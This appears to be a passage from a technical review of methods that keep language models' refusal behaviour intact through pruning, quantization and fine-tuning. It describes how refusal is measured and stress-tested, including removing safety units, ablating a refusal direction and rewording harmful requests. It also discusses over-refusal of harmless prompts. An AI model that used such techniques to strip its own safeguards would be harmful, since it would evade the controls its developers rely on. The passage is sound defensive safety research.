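If refusal depends on a few units, training could teach the rest of the network to refuse too. *Addition by Subtraction* ranks the units that respond most differently to harmful and harmless versions of similar requests. It switches off the top fifth of them and trains the model to prefer safe answers while those units are off. After every 200 steps it switches off another fifth, until all the ranked units are off. It then restores the original units, so the model should have both the old refusal mechanism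 and a new one.

The method was tested by searching the finished models for safety-critical units and removing them. A grader then scored the models' answers from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (fully harmful). Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71 without the method and 0.23 with it. The same preference training gave 0.52 with no units switched off and 0.50 with random units switched off, so about 40% of the improvement came from the additional safety training and the rest from switching off the right units. Switching them all off at the start was less effective, at 0.38.

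The models also resisted changes that the method hadn't trained them for. When the researchers removed a single refusal direction from the activations, Gemma's score was 0.08 instead of 0.80. Across ten ways of rewording harmful requests, the average share answered fell from 42% to 13% for Gemma and from 53% to 33% for Llama-3.2-3B. Those tests didn't include a control model given only preference training, so additional safety training could explain much of the gain.

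None of the tests covered quantization, noise or fine-tuning. The method spreads a behavior across more units, which would help it survive ordinary pruning only if the new units can replace the old ones. If pruning removes 20% of all units at random, ten essential units all survive 11% of the time, as in the earlier example with weights. If training creates a second set of ten that can produce refusals alone, at least one complete set survives 20% of the time. But if refusal comes to need all twenty units, all of them survive only 1% of the time.

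The four models lost little general ability, with MMLU scores changing by between −3.2 and +0.7 points. Refusals of harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer program, rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma and stayed level or fell in the others. However, the training data included 150 prompts from the same collection as the 100 test prompts. In the same comparison, a rival method, Deep Refusal, made Llama-3-8B refuse 48% of the harmless prompts. Preference training also requires keeping a second, frozen copy of the model in memory.

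A fixed list of safety units can go out of date as the weights change. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the search for them every few steps while fine-tuning the model for a new task. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without the current safety units, and to give similar output in the two cases.

Training on a new task and training for refusal often push the weights in opposing directions. When they do, Gao and colleagues pick one of the two gradients at random and remove the part that opposes the other. For example, if the task gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1), the corrected task gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which no longer opposes the safety gradient. They report an attack success rate near zero with task accuracy intact, but they tested the method against deliberate attacks.

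### Putting safety into the rounding

Ordinary quantizers try to reproduce a model's outputs and treat an error toward compliance like any other error. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use the pretrained model as an example of what to avoid. (PTQ stands for post-training quantization.) Their method, contrastive alignment quantization, minimizes

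KL(aligned ‖ compressed) − α · KL(pretrained ‖ compressed),

where KL is the divergence between two models' next-token probabilities. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the aligned model considers most likely. The second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and pretrained models.

Without retraining the weights, the method inserts a matrix T and its inverse into each layer, using the identity WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X), and searches for the T that gives the best result after rounding. Control engineers similarly search for the realization of a controller that best tolerates rounding.

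Suppose that, after a harmful request, the aligned model starts a refusal with probability 0.9 and the pretrained model with probability 0.2. One compressed model starts a refusal with probability 0.80 and another with probability 0.97. The 0.80 model is the closer copy of the aligned model on the first term alone, with a divergence of 0.037 against 0.053. With α = 0.75, the value Wee and colleagues chose, the full objective is −0.59 for the 0.80 model and −1.68 for the 0.97 model. Lower is better, so the full objective favors the more cautious model.

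An exact copy of the aligned model would get −1.02, which is also worse than the 0.97 model. Wee and colleagues state in an appendix that an exact copy is the best possible result when α = 1, but the example contradicts this at α = 1 too. The objective rewards more caution than the original model had, so users should test the compressed model on harmless requests, a test that the main results do not include.

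Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. The table compares their method with OSTQuant, which they built on. Safety here means accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe behavior.

| Model | Safety, unrounded | Safety, OSTQuant | Safety, contrastive | Task accuracy, OSTQuant | Task accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
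| Llama-2-7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 67.0% | 66.4% |

The gain in Llama-3.1 is probably somewhat inflated. As α rose from 0.1 to 1, the safety scores were 58.6, 58.7, 58.1, 60.1 and 59.0. They don't rise steadily, and the published setting is the one that scored highest. In addition, SafetyBench tests whether a model can identify safe behavior, and a model that can do so may still answer harmful requests. Wee and colleagues measured refusal in Qwen2-7B and report that their method had the best combination of the two.

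The method adds little computing time, taking 26 minutes instead of 22 for a model with 7 billion weights. It uses no safety data, only 128 passages from Wikipedia, but it requires the pretrained model, which developers don't always publish.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* takes the simpler approach of keeping the weights most important for safety at 16 bits and rounding the others. If 3% of the weights stay at 16 bits and the rest are rounded to 4, the average is 4.36 bits per weight, plus some storage to record which weights stayed at 16 bits. Mixing two formats can also slow the model down.

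Finding the right weights is harder, because searches with different harmful prompts find only partly overlapping sets. Liu and colleagues also found that Wanda, the pruning method, ranked the last four layers (28 to 31) highest, whereas the layers most sensitive to noise and rounding were 12, 24, 29 and 31. A weight that matters for refusal may therefore not be one that rounding is likely to harm.

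### Repair after fine-tuning

Engineers often fine-tune a model and then quantize it, so they could repair refusal in the second step. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, begin with the aligned model, before fine-tuning. For each layer, they fit a linear classifier that separates the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model and adjust the scaling and clipping of its numbers. For harmless requests, the adjustment keeps each layer's output close to the original. For harmful ones, it minimizes

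log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the classifier's score, positive on the harmful side. This penalty is 3.05 at m = −3, 0.69 at the boundary and 0.05 at m = 3, so it pushes the activations back to where the aligned model had them. Rounding doesn't restore refusal by itself here. The scaling and clipping settings act as a small set of trainable numbers.

After Llama-2-7B-chat was fine-tuned on clean Alpaca data with LoRA, 3.07% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful. Q-realign with 8-bit weights and activations reduced this to 0.77%, while the MMLU score fell from 48.4% to 47.6%. The percentages are consistent with 520 prompts, so the improvement would be about 12 answers. Changing only the prompt template reduced the rate to 0.96% without extra training. Q-realign made a much larger difference when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, cutting harmful answers from 40.4% to 7.9%.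 This matters to developers whose data might contain unnoticed harmful examples.

For a 7-billion-weight model, the repair took 1.4 hours on one processor and 7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14.5 hours and 28 gigabytes for the fine-tuning. It requires example harmful requests but no written refusals. Tan and colleagues measured task accuracy but not how often the model refuses harmless requests, which could rise if the repair also makes the model treat borderline requests as harmful.

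Neuron-level repair is more direct. An engineer finds the units that matter most for refusal, checks which of them changed most during fine-tuning, and replaces their weights with safer ones from a reference model. This takes no further training, but Tan and colleagues say such one-step repairs generally perform poorly in realistic conditions. In their tests, SafeLoRA, a one-step repair that corrects the fine-tuning change, reduced harmful answers only from 40.4% to 36.7% when 5% of the data was harmful. One reason may be that putting a few old weights back doesn't restore what they used to do. In the experiments on model editing, fine-tuning the layers around an edit could disable it even though the edited weights stayed the same.

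The simplest repair is still to train the model on a few more refusals. After training models on 5,000 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues restored refusal with 50 safety examples. In the two Llama versions trained with LoRA, none of the three general test scores fell by more than 0.1 point as a result.

### Testing the altered model

Whichever remedy a developer uses, they have to test the safety of the exact model being released, after the last change to its weights. Results from a similar model aren't enough, since Liu and colleagues' three nearly identical models differed by almost 5 points after their weights were rounded. The test should also use the same software, prompt format and text-generation settings as the released product, because any of these can change how often a model refuses.

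The original and modified models should answer the same prompts under the same conditions. If 25 of 1,000 harmful prompts change from refusal to compliance and 25 change the other way, the net change is zero, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. That rules out a rise in compliance of more than about 1.4 points with reasonable confidence. With 300 prompts and the same rate of change, the limit is 2.5 points. A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts could still have a true rate of about 1%, or 10,000 harmful answers per million such requests. Evaluators should also report results by topic, since fine-tuning can weaken refusal of fraud or malware requests more than refusal of other harmful requests.

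One judge isn't enough to score a compressed model's safety. Liu and colleagues' Qwen2-7B wrote nonsense after its weights were heavily rounded, and its attack success rate was 0% or 100% depending on the scoring method. A second judge, a check for repetitive text, or a person reading a sample of the answers would have caught the problem.

The test also needs harmless requests, including some that merely sound dangerous, to detect a model that refuses too much. Written tasks that the original model nearly always completes would help show whether a drop in refusals is specific to safety or part of a general decline. The developer should set the largest acceptable loss for each measure before running the test, since it is easy to justify accepting a result after seeing it.
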